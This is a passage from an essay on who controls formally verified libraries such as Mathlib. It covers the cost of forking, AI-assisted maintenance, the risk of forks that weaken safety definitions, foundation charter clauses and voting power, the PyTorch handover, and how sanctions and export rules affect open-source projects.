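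2 + 5 × (1.2 + 1.5) = $15.5 million

This is more than the cost of staying, so a steward that can do the same calculation will ignore the threat to leave. If AI halves the cost of maintenance, the total falls to $12.5 million and the threat becomes credible.

| Situation | Set-up | Maintenance | Lost recognition | Five-year total | Yearly harm at which a fork breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
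| No help from AI | $2m | $6m | $7.5m | $15.5m | $3.1m |
| AI halves maintenance | $2m | $3m | $7.5m | $12.5m | $2.5m |
| Regulators accept the fork after two years | $2m | $6m | $3m | $11m | $2.2m |
| Both | $2m | $3m | $3m | $8m | $1.6m |

The last column gives the most that the steward could cost its users each year before they had a reason to leave. Even in the best case, the steward could cost them $1.6 million a year, so the threat of a fork limits abuse but doesn't prevent it. Early recognition by regulators saves the users $4.5 million, 50% more than AI does. A regulator could therefore strengthen the users' position at little expense by announcing in advance how it would assess a fork.

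The table treats the users as one group. If many small users share the loss, each has reason to wait for others to pay for the fork, so the threat is most believable when a few large companies bear most of the harm.

### The record of forks

One of the best-known recent forks of ordinary software began after HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, in August 2023 so that competitors could not use new versions in rival products. Four companies whose businesses relied on Terraform promised to pay for 18 full-time engineers for five years, which would come to $18 million at $200,000 per engineer per year. The Linux Foundation agreed to host their fork, OpenTofu, about six weeks after the licence change, and its developers published a stable version in January 2024.

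HashiCorp kept its new licence and restricted its online catalogue of Terraform add-ons to users of its own products. The old licence had given OpenTofu's developers the right to use the code but not the catalogue, so they had to build their own.

The fork of Redis, a fast database, took even less time. Its owner tightened the licence in March 2024. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle, and a stable version followed in April. In May 2025 Redis began to offer an open-source licence again. Its chief executive wrote that the stricter licence had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. The company wanted some of its users back but was content to lose the largest two, so losing users to a fork does not always harm the organisation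 they leave.

A fork can also lead to a settlement that gives contributors a say in the project. Joyent, a company, owned the name of Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, and controlled its development. Several leading contributors wanted a say in that development, so in December 2014, 21 months after the last major release, they started a fork called io.js with an open technical committee. They published their first version in January 2015. Joyent then agreed to move Node.js to an independent foundation, the io.js developers voted to join, and in September 2015 the two groups released a combined version under the original name.

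Gregorio Robles and Jesús González-Barahona studied 220 notable forks in 2012 and found that very few ever merged with the original. Notable forks were once rare. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* notes that Robles and González-Barahona found only 13 from before 1998. A larger study, by Shurui Zhou, Bogdan Vasilescu and Christian Kästner in 2020, identified 15,306 hard forks on GitHub. Many had begun as ordinary copies that drifted away from the original, and their owners often saw them as alternatives rather than rivals. The total therefore doesn't mean that thousands of stewards have faced a revolt.

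Copying a project is far easier than continuing it. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) studied popular GitHub projects that had failed. The typical one had 400 copies, but users rarely adopted any of them as a replacement. *Forking Around* (2021) points to a risk for the original as well, citing earlier work that found few communities had survived a hard fork. Terraform and Redis both survived hard forks, although each had a company to pay its developers.

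*The New Dynamics of Open Source* gives some reason to think a successful fork can reduce dependence on one company. It compared OpenTofu, Valkey and a third fork with the projects they came from, and found that people from a wider range of organisations worked on the forks, especially where a neutral foundation hosted them.

In all three disputes described here, users had an obvious grievance to unite around, either a new licence or a long wait for a release. Users of a captured library might have no grievance that clear. If the steward reviews outsiders' proposals slowly and leaves children out of a traffic model, users may put up with a little more each year and never see a clear moment to leave. Open conflict over control can prompt people to leave, as it did when the ousted RubyGems maintainers started a rival service, but most routes to capture involve no open conflict.

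### How AI changes the cost

In February 2026, Buzzard asked Lean users what would go wrong if somebody forked Mathlib, let AI fill the copy with badly written but valid proofs, and left AI to maintain it. He suspected this was a bad idea and wanted a coherent argument for why.

In reply, Joseph Myers suggested that AI-written proofs might be ten times too long at every level, because the AI would write long steps, add unnecessary lemmas and repeat whole sections. A result three levels deep would then be 1,000 times too long. Bryan Wang thought the fork would more likely fail because AI companies would not cooperate, and each would keep a private copy once a famous problem seemed within reach. Wang later argued in the fork's favor that if people were going to produce AI-written libraries anyway, one shared fork that followed Mathlib would be better than dozens that drifted apart.

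Definitions worried people more than proofs did. Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude to define a connected reductive group, an object from advanced algebra, and the model left out an essential condition. Even experts had needed three attempts to find good Lean definitions of some other objects.

In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman quotes in full the rules that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already drafted for merely-true, a library of AI-written proofs. The library would accept anything that compiled, with no human review. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer worked and hope that somebody's AI would restore it. thequantummilkman feared that large parts of the library would regularly disappear.

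Tau Ceti, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative set up later, repairs files instead. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that compiles, then proposes an update to it. AI agents fix whatever the update breaks in Tau Ceti, while the target version stays the same so that newer changes to Mathlib don't add to the repairs. The update takes effect only after a full rebuild, a check of the axioms and a review. Less than a year after the *sloplib* discussion, software was doing much of the work that had made a fork seem so hard to maintain.

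Smaller projects use similar methods. AINTLIB, a library of number theory, relies on four Claude accounts for its upkeep, including updates to Mathlib. If each account cost $200 a month, the bill would be $9,600 a year, far less than one engineer's salary.

A fork of Mathlib would not get all of these savings. Tau Ceti and AINTLIB build on Mathlib, so Mathlib's maintainers still improve the foundations. Tau Ceti also follows all of Mathlib's design decisions. A fork that rejected one of those decisions would have to reconcile each later improvement with its own version, and an early disagreement could affect thousands of proofs.

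AI might also make reviewers easier to replace. In Tau Ceti, even a human who finds a fault in the code is supposed to report it and leave the repair to AI agents. The public review criteria require AI reviewers to check for definitions that miss their intended meaning and theorems that are true for trivial reasons, and anyone with a subscription to a suitable model can run the same review. A fork could therefore copy Tau Ceti's review process as well as its code. Somebody has already copied the arrangement for EpsilonEridani, a library that includes physics. Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists EpsilonEridani among nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti.

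People still hold the control rights that matter most. They write the review criteria and the roadmaps for what the library should contain, and human administrators must approve changes to the project's infrastructure. Tau Ceti's GitHub page shows no public members, so outsiders can't use it to identify the administrators. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The project would like its largest contributors to support reviews as well, either by paying for them or by running their own models. An AI developer that ran its own models could end up supplying the reviewers of its own proposals.

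Code that takes little effort to produce is also of little use if nobody wants to build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that after the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions, the mathematicians already working on the problem tried to clean up the AI-written code for eight dimensions, then found it easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI. Their account suggests that a fork needs people who understand its definitions, and many of Tau Ceti's definitions remain unaudited. Avigad and colleagues want formal libraries to rely on human-managed libraries, above all Mathlib. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) reports that they also want libraries to stay compatible with every version of Lean and Mathlib, and that they want a nonprofit platform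 where mathematicians control the tools.

So far, the largest AI projects have added to Mathlib instead of competing with it. In November 2026, Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts it at about 16 million lines, more than six times the size of Mathlib, and credits Mathlib's community with work that made it possible. A company that can produce that much code could probably afford to maintain a fork of Mathlib, but it would gain little while others maintain the original for free and most mathematicians use it.

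### Forking to get weaker definitions

Forking also helps a developer whose product can't meet the official definitions. Suppose a library counts any contact at more than 1 m/s as a collision, and a company's robots sometimes bump into people at 1.5 m/s. The company could fork the library, raise the threshold to 2 m/s and prove that its robots never collide with anyone. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, and the Apache licence would even let the company keep its new definition secret. If AI makes forking less work, that will apply to forks like this as well as honest ones.

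A regulator can't rely on software to notice that the word "collision" has changed its meaning. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no program can translate every mathematical text into a formal language and always preserve its meaning. Their result concerns texts in general, and a person could still spot the change by reading this definition, but they would have to know that it needed checking.

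One answer is to require each certificate to name the exact version of the library it uses. Palomar already requires this for mathematical results. Each submission must include a 40-character identifier, which a program calculates from the files and their history, so an altered copy gets a different one. Palomar also publishes the exact statement of each result and a list of the libraries the result depends on. A regulator with a list of approved versions could then reject the robot maker's certificate at once, or ask to see the fork.

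A user can tell from the identifier only that something has changed. If a fork differs from the official library in three definitions, a program can pick them out and an expert can read them in an afternoon. After several years of separate development, there may be thousands of harmless differences, and the new collision threshold would be easy to miss among them. A regulator that keeps an old version on its approved list also has to decide what to do when somebody finds an error in it.

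The regulator could ask the fork's developers for one more proof, that every event the official library counts as a collision is also a collision in the fork:

```
∀ e, Official.Collision e → Fork.Collision e
```

If this holds, and both libraries use the same world model, a robot that never has a collision by the fork's definition never has one by the official definition either. The robot maker could not prove it, because a bump at 1.5 m/s is a collision in the official library but not in the fork. Users who forked to lower the threshold to 0.5 m/s could prove it easily, since anything faster than 1 m/s is also faster than 0.5 m/s. They could keep their stricter definition and still satisfy a regulator that recognised only the official one, so losing recognition would harm them much less.

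This test favours users who leave because the official definitions are too lenient. It doesn't help newcomers when a steward has made the definitions needlessly strict to keep them out. A newcomer's fork would need a looser definition, which no proof could reconcile with the official one, so the newcomer would have to persuade the regulator that the looser definition was safe.

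## Charter clauses meant to keep a foundation neutral

Users who lack the resources to fork a library depend on its steward's charter, the binding rules on the steward's purpose, seats, votes and assets. Many open-source projects belong to a foundation, a nonprofit whose charter is meant to stop any one company from taking control. A verification library's steward could borrow most of the clauses it needs from existing foundations.

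Open-source organizations divide votes in different ways. The Apache Software Foundation admits only individuals as members and gives sponsoring companies no vote. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, lets its contributors elect a steering committee. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, has directors from both paying companies and the project itself.

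The newest of these foundations, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), began in December 2025 as a home for tools that AI agents use. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside software and data, and its rival OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI*, the payments company Block contributed a third tool. Those three companies and Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft became its "Platinum" members, who pay the highest fee.

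| Foundation or project | Who votes | Limit on one company | Who makes technical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Individual members | No majority on a project's committee, though this is hard to enforce | Each project's committee |
| Kubernetes | Contributors | Two of seven committee seats | Groups of specialists |
| Rust Foundation | Paying members and the project's leaders | One director for each Platinum member | The separate Rust Project |
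| AAIF | Paying members | One board seat for each Platinum member | Each project, but a committee of Platinum members reviews new ones |

### Keeping money out of technical decisions

A charter can give funders a vote on the budget without giving them one on what goes into the library. The Rust Foundation manages Rust's servers, trademark and events, while the Rust Project develops the language. The foundation's *Bylaws* include the sentence "Participation in the Projects shall not be limited to Members."

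OpenAI joined on these terms in June 2026. The Rust Foundation (2026) announced that the company would contribute $600,000 in total, including its membership fee and extra money for maintainers. In return, OpenAI got a seat on the foundation's board, filled by Predrag Gruevski, an employee who already maintained a Rust tool. The seat lets OpenAI vote on the foundation's business but not on the design of the language.

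In the power-grid example, a clause like this would stop the AI developer from voting on whether a two-minute loss of supply counts as an outage. The developer could still vote on which parts of the grid model to pay for.

A neutrality clause does little if the funder's staff hold the technical posts. When PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, moved from Meta to a foundation in 2022, Meta (2022) said the move would not change PyTorch's technical governance. Yue and Nagle (2025) point out in *Igniting Innovation* that only Meta employees could give final approval to changes as late as July 2024, because Meta ran its own products on the newest version of the code. A charter for a verification library should therefore cover the build servers and the accounts that publish releases, as well as the votes.

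The AAIF separates money from technical decisions less than Rust does. Its board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, in meetings that anyone can watch. Each project has its own process for changing its code. If a verification library joined a foundation like this, the Platinum members would have no direct vote on its definitions, but they could reject a rival library with stricter definitions.

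### A limit on seats per employer

Kubernetes allows any one company "a maximum of one-third representation" on its steering committee, or two of the seven seats. If a job change or a takeover pushes a company above one-third, enough of its people must resign to bring it back under the limit. If they won't, the company loses all its seats and the project holds a special election. The members who left in 2025 worked for Bloomberg and Intel, according to *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025). The project's *Steering* page lists current members from SUSE, Red Hat and Google, among others.

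Other projects have chosen similar limits on how many committee members can come from one company. CNCF's *The Steering Committee Elections Template* recommends a limit of one-third on committees with seven or more members, and of two people on smaller ones. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council September Representative Selections* (2024) set a limit of two people on the council that leads the project, and the project's *Leadership Council March 2026 Representative Selections* (2026) still referred to such a limit. Rust Commercial Network's *RCN Governance* is stricter and allows only one person per company on its committee.

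A charter that doesn't limit how many directors can come from one organisation may leave members to argue about it during an election, when the argument looks like an attack on a candidate. That happened in April 2026 at PeeringDB, a database that network operators use to arrange connections. Its bylaws allowed affiliated members only one vote but did not stop two people from the same organisation from becoming directors. On the mailing list (PeeringDB, 2026), Barry O'Donovan called for a limit of one director per organisation and added that he would happily vote for either of the candidates concerned.

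The limit also needs a definition of "company". The Rust Foundation treats two firms as related, and makes them share one Platinum director, only if one owns more than half of the other or a third party owns more than half of both. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and all three have seats on the AAIF's board. Under the Rust Foundation's definition, they would count as three separate companies. Kubernetes leaves doubtful cases to the committee members who aren't involved, which is more flexible but relies on their judgement.

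A funder can also influence people it doesn't employ. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants would count as a university employee under most charters. A stricter clause could count people as affiliated with the company if they receive more than, say, a tenth of their income or research money from it.

A company can also gain influence through elections, because a cap on seats doesn't limit how many voters it employs. A company with 40 per cent of the voters could fill its two seats and then help choose the outsiders who fill the rest. Kubernetes requires each candidate to have endorsements from voters at three different employers. It also bars companies from soliciting votes for their staff, and asks candidates to treat elections as "brand free". These rules make an organised campaign harder, but they can't stop colleagues from voting the same way.

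### What a cap does to voting power

A company's share of the seats can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a voter can change the result. For each voter, it counts the groups that have enough votes to win but would lose if that voter left. The voter's power is its count divided by the total for all voters.

Suppose a committee has six seats and needs four votes to pass anything. Company A has three seats, company B has two, and an independent member, C, has one. Each company's members always vote together.

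| Winning group | Votes | Whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | A, B |
| A and C | 4 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 6 | A |

A has three of the five marks, while B and C have one each, so their powers are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has a second seat but no more power than C. A also has a veto, because B and C have only three votes between them.

CSLib's steering committee has the same split between Amazon, Google DeepMind and everyone else. But bloc voting and the four-vote rule are assumptions, and nothing suggests that the members tied to Amazon vote as a bloc. If all six members voted independently, each would have a sixth of the voting power.

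Under CNCF's recommended limit of two people, company A would lose one seat. If that seat went to a second independent member, D, the split would be 2-2-1-1. A and B could win together, and either could win with both C and D. A-B-C and A-B-D would also win, but only A and B would be essential to them. Nobody would be essential if all four voted together. A and B would have four marks each, and C and D two each, so their powers would be 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A would no longer have a veto, though A and B could still pass anything they agreed on.

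The number of votes needed matters as much as the cap.

| Seats held by each bloc | Votes needed | Power of each bloc | Blocs with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1 | 4 of 6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | The largest |
| 3-2-1 | 5 of 6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | The two largest |
| 2-2-1-1 | 4 of 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | None |
| 2-2-1-1 | 5 of 6 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | The two largest |
| 2-2-2-1 | 4 of 7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | None |

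A five-vote rule gives a veto to every company with two seats, and in the 3-2-1 case it leaves the independent member with no power. Kubernetes' rules would permit the split in the last row, where any two of the three companies could pass a decision and the seventh member's vote would never change the result. A limit of one-third per company therefore protects independent members only if enough of them win seats.

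The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, but in real committees some combinations are more likely than others. Two rival robot makers may rarely agree, and an independent member with few votes can change other members' votes by arguing well. The calculation is most useful for finding vetoes and powerless seats before anyone adopts a charter.

### Votes for people who don't pay

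A foundation that gives votes only to paying companies leaves out most of the volunteers who write a library and many of the people who rely on it. The Rust Foundation reserves some board seats for Project Directors, whom the project's leaders elect, and says they "have equal voting power" to the companies' directors. The Kubernetes project holds one of the two developer seats on CNCF's governing board, according to the project's list of committee members.

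If a charter reserves a fixed number of seats for contributors, their share of the vote shrinks as more companies join. Five contributors have half the votes alongside five companies, but a third alongside ten. A charter can prevent this by reserving a share of the votes instead of a number of seats. It should also specify whether a contributor who works for a paying member can take a reserved seat, since that would give the employer a second vote.

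Somebody must then decide who counts as a contributor. Kubernetes generally gives a vote to project members who made a certain number of contributions in the past year, counting comments and reviews as well as code. People whose work the count misses can apply for an exception. A company could now use AI agents to produce such activity in bulk, so a verification library would do better to count work that a maintainer has accepted.

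Any rule based on contributions still leaves out a hospital that only buys certified software. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts OpenStack, opens individual membership to anyone interested in its purpose. That rule would let in the hospital's safety engineer, but also 500 employees of a robot maker. A verification library could instead reserve seats for buyers, regulators or patients' groups and let each choose its own representative. The Agentic AI Foundation lets nonprofits, universities and government bodies join free as Associate members, but they get no vote, according to its *Members* page.

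### The name, the licence and the copyright

A charter should require a library's founder to transfer the library's name to the foundation permanently. A founder can get around this by only licensing the name to the foundation and keeping the right to cancel the licence, so users need to see the transfer agreement itself.

Even when a foundation owns a project's name, it matters who decides how the name may be used. Kubernetes has its steering committee work with CNCF to decide "which things can be called" Kubernetes. In a verification library, whoever had this power could stop users of a stricter fork from describing their certificates as compatible with the official library. The charter could remove much of that discretion by setting a test. For example, it could let any fork call itself compatible if its developers prove that its definitions are at least as strict as the official ones.

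The charter needs a copyright clause because some companies ask contributors to sign over their rights, which lets the company change the licence for the whole project. If contributors keep their own copyright, nobody can do that alone. But a permissive licence such as Apache's would still allow later versions on stricter terms, so the charter must also require every future official release to be open.

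The Rust Foundation makes such changes difficult but not impossible. A material change to its intellectual property policy, including its choice of software licences, needs a supermajority of the directors and 60 days' written notice to all members. The notice gives a member time to resign before the change takes effect. A hospital that had just bought robots to use for the next ten years would need longer than 60 days, and it would have no right to the notice unless it was a member.

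### Disclosure and recusal

The Rust Foundation expects its directors to disclose conflicts of interest and to declare every year that they have followed its policy. Its *Board Director Role Description* adds that company directors will sometimes have to support decisions that go beyond their employer's interests. A conflict-of-interest policy can miss the conflicts that matter most in a verification library if it covers only directors' personal finances. The charter should also require people to disclose which certificates their employer is seeking and which definitions those certificates use.

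Recusal can block a decision when a committee needs a fixed number of votes. Suppose three members of a six-member committee come from company A and withdraw from a decision about their own product. The other three all want a stricter definition, but they can't pass it because the committee still needs four votes. Kubernetes, for example, normally requires a majority of all seven seats even if some members abstain. A charter can avoid the problem by counting only the members entitled to vote on the matter and by naming substitutes in case too few remain.

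Rules for removing people have a similar flaw. In Kubernetes, six of the seven committee members must vote to remove somebody. If two members work for the same company and support each other, the other five can't remove either of them.

### Reserves and closure

A charter can require the steward to keep a year's spending in reserve and to use it only when income falls. The clause should count only money in the bank and assets the steward could sell quickly, because the board may be tempted to include things that would disappear if the funder left. In the earlier example, the library's $4 million reserve would last about seven months. If half of it were credits for the funder's cloud servers, the cash would last only about three and a half months.

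A foundation's charter should specify who gets the name, website, servers and remaining money if the foundation closes. Otherwise the largest funder could let the foundation fail and then buy the name. The usual remedy is to leave everything to another nonprofit with the same purpose. American tax law requires charities such as Apache to dedicate their remaining assets to charitable or public purposes. The Rust Foundation is registered as a business league, which doesn't have that requirement, so its own rules matter more.

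A closure clause covers only what the foundation still owns when it closes, so it can't cover build servers that a company has lent. A board could also sell the foundation's name cheaply a month before closing, so the same restriction should apply to any transfer of important assets while the foundation is open.

### Who may amend the rules

A majority that can amend the charter can remove every other protection in it. Kubernetes' steering committee may adapt its own role and structure as the project needs, and it considers changes to its charter under its own operating procedures, so the people the rules restrain have a large say in changing them. CNCF recommends allowing at least a week for comments before a committee votes on a charter change. A week may be enough for software developers who follow the project every day, but a regulator would probably need months.

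Many charters require a supermajority for amendments. On a board of eight company directors and four contributors, a two-thirds rule would let the company directors abolish the contributors' seats without any contributor's consent. If the charter also required a majority of the contributors, at least three of the four would have to agree. But two contributors could then block a useful amendment, and a company that employed both would have a veto.

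A board might also change who can vote and then change the rules. To guard against this, the OpenInfra Foundation lets its board create new classes of members but requires a bylaw amendment to give them votes. Special rights for a founder are a different risk. The *.NET Foundation Bylaws* name Microsoft as the "Founding Member" and give it a part in electing the board, alongside the other eligible members. A founder may reasonably want some assurance before it gives up a valuable project, but such a right should expire on a fixed date because the founder is unlikely to vote to end it.

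### PyTorch after Meta

Yue and Nagle used PyTorch to study how companies respond when one firm gives up formal control of a software project. Meta employees had made about 70 per cent of the changes to PyTorch's code. In September 2022 Meta announced that a new foundation under the Linux Foundation would take over, with a board that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD. PyTorch was already open source and kept the same licence, so the researchers could study the change in control separately from any change in access.

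They collected the public history of changes by 4,138 contributors between April 2020 and September 2023, and inferred contributors' employers from their email addresses and online profiles. They compared how likely each contributor was to make at least one change in a given month before, during and after the move. The transition began in April 2022, when Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed in principle and were privately recruiting other companies. These are the averages implied by their estimates.

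| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta employees | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Chip makers' employees | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other companies' employees | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| People with no known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Chip makers' employees became about twice as likely to contribute. Employees of other outside companies, which mostly use PyTorch in their own products or rent it out on their servers, were about as likely to contribute as before. Meta's participation rose during the transition and then fell sharply. The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The abstract of *Igniting Innovation* (Nagle, 2024) calls the decrease "significant", whereas the 2025 draft of the same study calls it small. Overall, the number of active contributors barely grew.

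The researchers explain the pattern with Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory of ownership. A chip maker has to write code that fits PyTorch to its hardware, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for the chip. A company that only builds products with PyTorch has less to fear because it can keep using the open code whatever Meta decides. NVIDIA was the only chip maker that contributed less after the move, and its chips were already too popular for Meta to drop.

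The surge in demand for AI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is unlikely to explain the difference. Yue and Nagle tested whether it would have drawn in the chip makers anyway by looking at TensorFlow, a similar program that Google still controlled, and found that chip makers did not pull ahead of other companies there. A seat on the board doesn't explain the difference either, since the increase came mainly from chip makers that were not on the first board.

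The study covers only one project, and everyone who worked on PyTorch experienced the same change, so there was no completely unaffected group for comparison. For all outside companies together, the increase was statistically clear during the transition but not afterwards. Meta's staff kept the final say over changes to the code, so the companies may have responded more to the new board's promise of neutrality than to any real loss of control by Meta. The Linux Foundation helps fund Nagle's research laboratory, though it had no role in the study.

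The heaviest users of a verification library may resemble the chip makers, because a change to its definitions can undo years of their work. A neutral charter might therefore persuade more of them to contribute. But a steward that gets 70 per cent of its labour from one company shouldn't expect newcomers to replace that labour quickly if the company loses interest when it loses control.

### Objections to foundations

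Critics say foundations sell influence. Platinum membership in the AAIF costs a Linux Foundation member $350,000 and includes a guaranteed board seat and influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. Gold members pay $200,000 and share one seat. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon, named 18 new Gold members in February 2026. At the listed prices, those 18 would pay a total of $3.6 million, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million and hold eight seats.

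Companies have taken all eight Platinum places at the Agentic AI Foundation, so a new AI developer could not buy one. Total membership had reached 190 organisations by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Some foundations let existing members block new ones. The prpl Foundation's *Bylaws and Antitrust Policy* requires the consent of the sitting Platinum directors before another Platinum member can join. Other foundations sell memberships that carry many votes. The AlmaLinux Foundation, which supports a version of the Linux operating system, gives each Platinum member fifty votes in every election.

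Defenders of paid seats can answer that a published price is better than private influence. Anyone can find out what OpenAI paid to join the Rust Foundation and what it got, but only the Lean FRO and Amazon know the terms of Amazon's gift. One seat among nine also gives a company little power unless others agree with it. This answer is good for budgets and conferences but weaker for safety definitions, because a robot maker that would gain $2 million from a lenient definition of collision could easily afford the fee. A verification library should therefore sell seats only on the body that handles money.

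Rival members may also collude. With seats split 2-2-1-1, company A could vote for a lenient definition of collision in return for company B voting for a lenient definition of outage. Their four votes would pass both, and neither company would exceed its cap. Competition law may not deter them much. The Rust Foundation's members say they intend to comply with an American law that treats joint research ventures more leniently than ordinary agreements between competitors.

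A deal between rivals is harder to arrange and hide than a decision inside one company, especially if members must vote in public and give reasons. Giving seats to buyers and insurers, who would bear the cost of such a deal, helps more. Without those seats, a single funder with nothing to certify may still be the safer choice.

The remaining complaint is that neutral governance is slow. Committees need notice, meetings and votes, while a single funder such as ARIA can redirect £18 million after one phone call. The AAIF's first months suggest that rivals can sometimes move quickly too. Seven weeks after the foundation began, it launched an extension that lets outside tools display forms and charts inside a chatbot conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the extension together. Nalley credits the neutral foundation, although the two companies built on earlier work and both wanted the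 result.

A charter can also set different waiting periods for different decisions. Maintainers should be free to repair a soundness bug within the hour, as Lean's developers did in July 2026, and to report to the board afterwards. A change to the standard braking rate could wait 60 days, because every maker would need to check which of its certificates would fail. But if the existing rate proved dangerous, the charter should let the steward warn users at once and withdraw the rate before the members agree on a new one.

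## Stewardship among rival states

A foundation's charter can bind its members but not the government of the country where the foundation is legally based. Suppose an American foundation runs a verification library under a charter that gives no company more than two of 12 committee seats. If the US government imposes sanctions on a foreign robot maker, the foundation may have to stop working with that company's staff, however the committee votes.

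A library is subject to national law through its legal seat, the companies that own its servers, and the countries where its maintainers live. Lean has strong ties to the United States. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative both operate under American nonprofits, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which hosts the code of Lean and Mathlib. In 2019, US sanctions led GitHub to restrict some services for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, although they could still use public projects. GitHub restored full service in Iran in 2021, after the US government granted it a licence.

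### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation responded to this problem by moving from the United States to Switzerland. RISC-V is an open standard that lists the basic instructions a processor must carry out, and any chip maker can design a processor around it. The foundation sets the standard and controls who may use the trademark. It had more than 325 members, including the American company Qualcomm and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reported that the Pentagon had supported the technology's development and that several foreign members feared the US government might restrict trade in it. eeNews Europe's *RISC-V Foundation will move to Switzerland* reported that the foundation's chief executive had heard from around the world that people would be "a lot more comfortable"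 if it were based outside the United States.

The RISC-V Foundation became a Swiss association in March 2020 and is now called RISC-V International. It says that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V, and that the move did not circumvent any existing rule. The move was meant to reduce uncertainty about the future. Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory of ownership would predict that companies demand this when they spend years designing chips around a standard.

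American companies and engineers remained subject to US law after the move. In October 2023 several members of Congress urged the government to restrict American work with China on RISC-V, and one of them, Michael McCaul, suggested requiring an export licence for such work. A rule like that could divide the people who write the standard even if it placed no restrictions on the Swiss association itself.

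A foundation that moves to Switzerland is still subject to a government's laws, and Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Swiss government is less likely than the one the foundation left to take part in a dispute between rival states. This gives Chinese and American members some protection, but it would have given Russian members less.

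### The Russian maintainers of Linux

In October 2024, Russian maintainers were removed from the Linux kernel project because of sanctions. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Its MAINTAINERS file names the people responsible for each part of it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed 11 Russian programmers from the file, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements". He added that they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation", as Saran (2024) reported in *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked*.

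One of the 11, Serge Semin, wrote to the developers' mailing list that he had asked a senior maintainer which requirements these were and received no answer. Another maintainer, Bottomley (2024), replied the same day in *Re: linux: Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, apologising for how the developers had handled the matter and summarising the legal advice behind it. Under that advice, nobody could stay in the file if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list, was subject to a sanctions programme, or belonged to a listed company. Semin's employer was on the list. It's FOSS quotes Bottomley as saying that the developers had "finally" obtained clearance to publish the advice, so the people affected lost their positions before the developers were cleared to explain why.

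The legal test was based on people's employers, not their nationality. Bottomley explained that the developers could not ignore US law because all of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. A legal seat in Switzerland would not have changed that.

Semin and the others lost the right to approve changes, but their code stayed in Linux. Bottomley hoped that removing the names would satisfy the Treasury and that the developers would not "have to remove any existing patches". Removing code would do far more damage to a verification library. If an engineer at a sanctioned carmaker had written the definition of a vehicle, deleting it would break every proof that imports it, including those written by companies in countries that had imposed no sanctions.

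Some projects have gone further than Linux. The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025) reports that OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, blocked Russian internet addresses from its code repository in August 2024 and barred Russian developers from contributing. Dan Lorenc, a software security specialist, defended the decision on the grounds that those excluded "can always fork."

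That is true of the code. A government could even get a fork recognized at home, which is usually difficult, by ordering its regulator to accept certificates based on it. But those certificates would do little to convince anyone abroad, and states share a library mainly to convince others.

### Published code under export rules

Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, whereas export controls restrict particular goods, software or knowledge. The difference matters for open libraries because US export rules do not apply to most published software, meaning software that anyone can obtain, as the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains. The regulation's text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, also exempts material that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers in order to publish it.

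The rules are stricter for encryption. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* says that developers who publish unusual encryption methods may have to email the code's web address to the Commerce Department and the NSA, which designed Dual_EC_DRBG. A library of verified cryptography might occasionally have to do this, which would take a few minutes.

Publishing software gives much less protection against sanctions than against export controls. According to the Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions*, many sanctions apply whether or not the software is public, and a person can violate them without knowing they exist. US law can therefore leave everyone free to download Linux while preventing some people from maintaining it. The Treasury's sanctions list is separate from the Commerce Department's export control list. A company on only the Commerce list may be unable to buy American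 chips but still able to work on open-source software.

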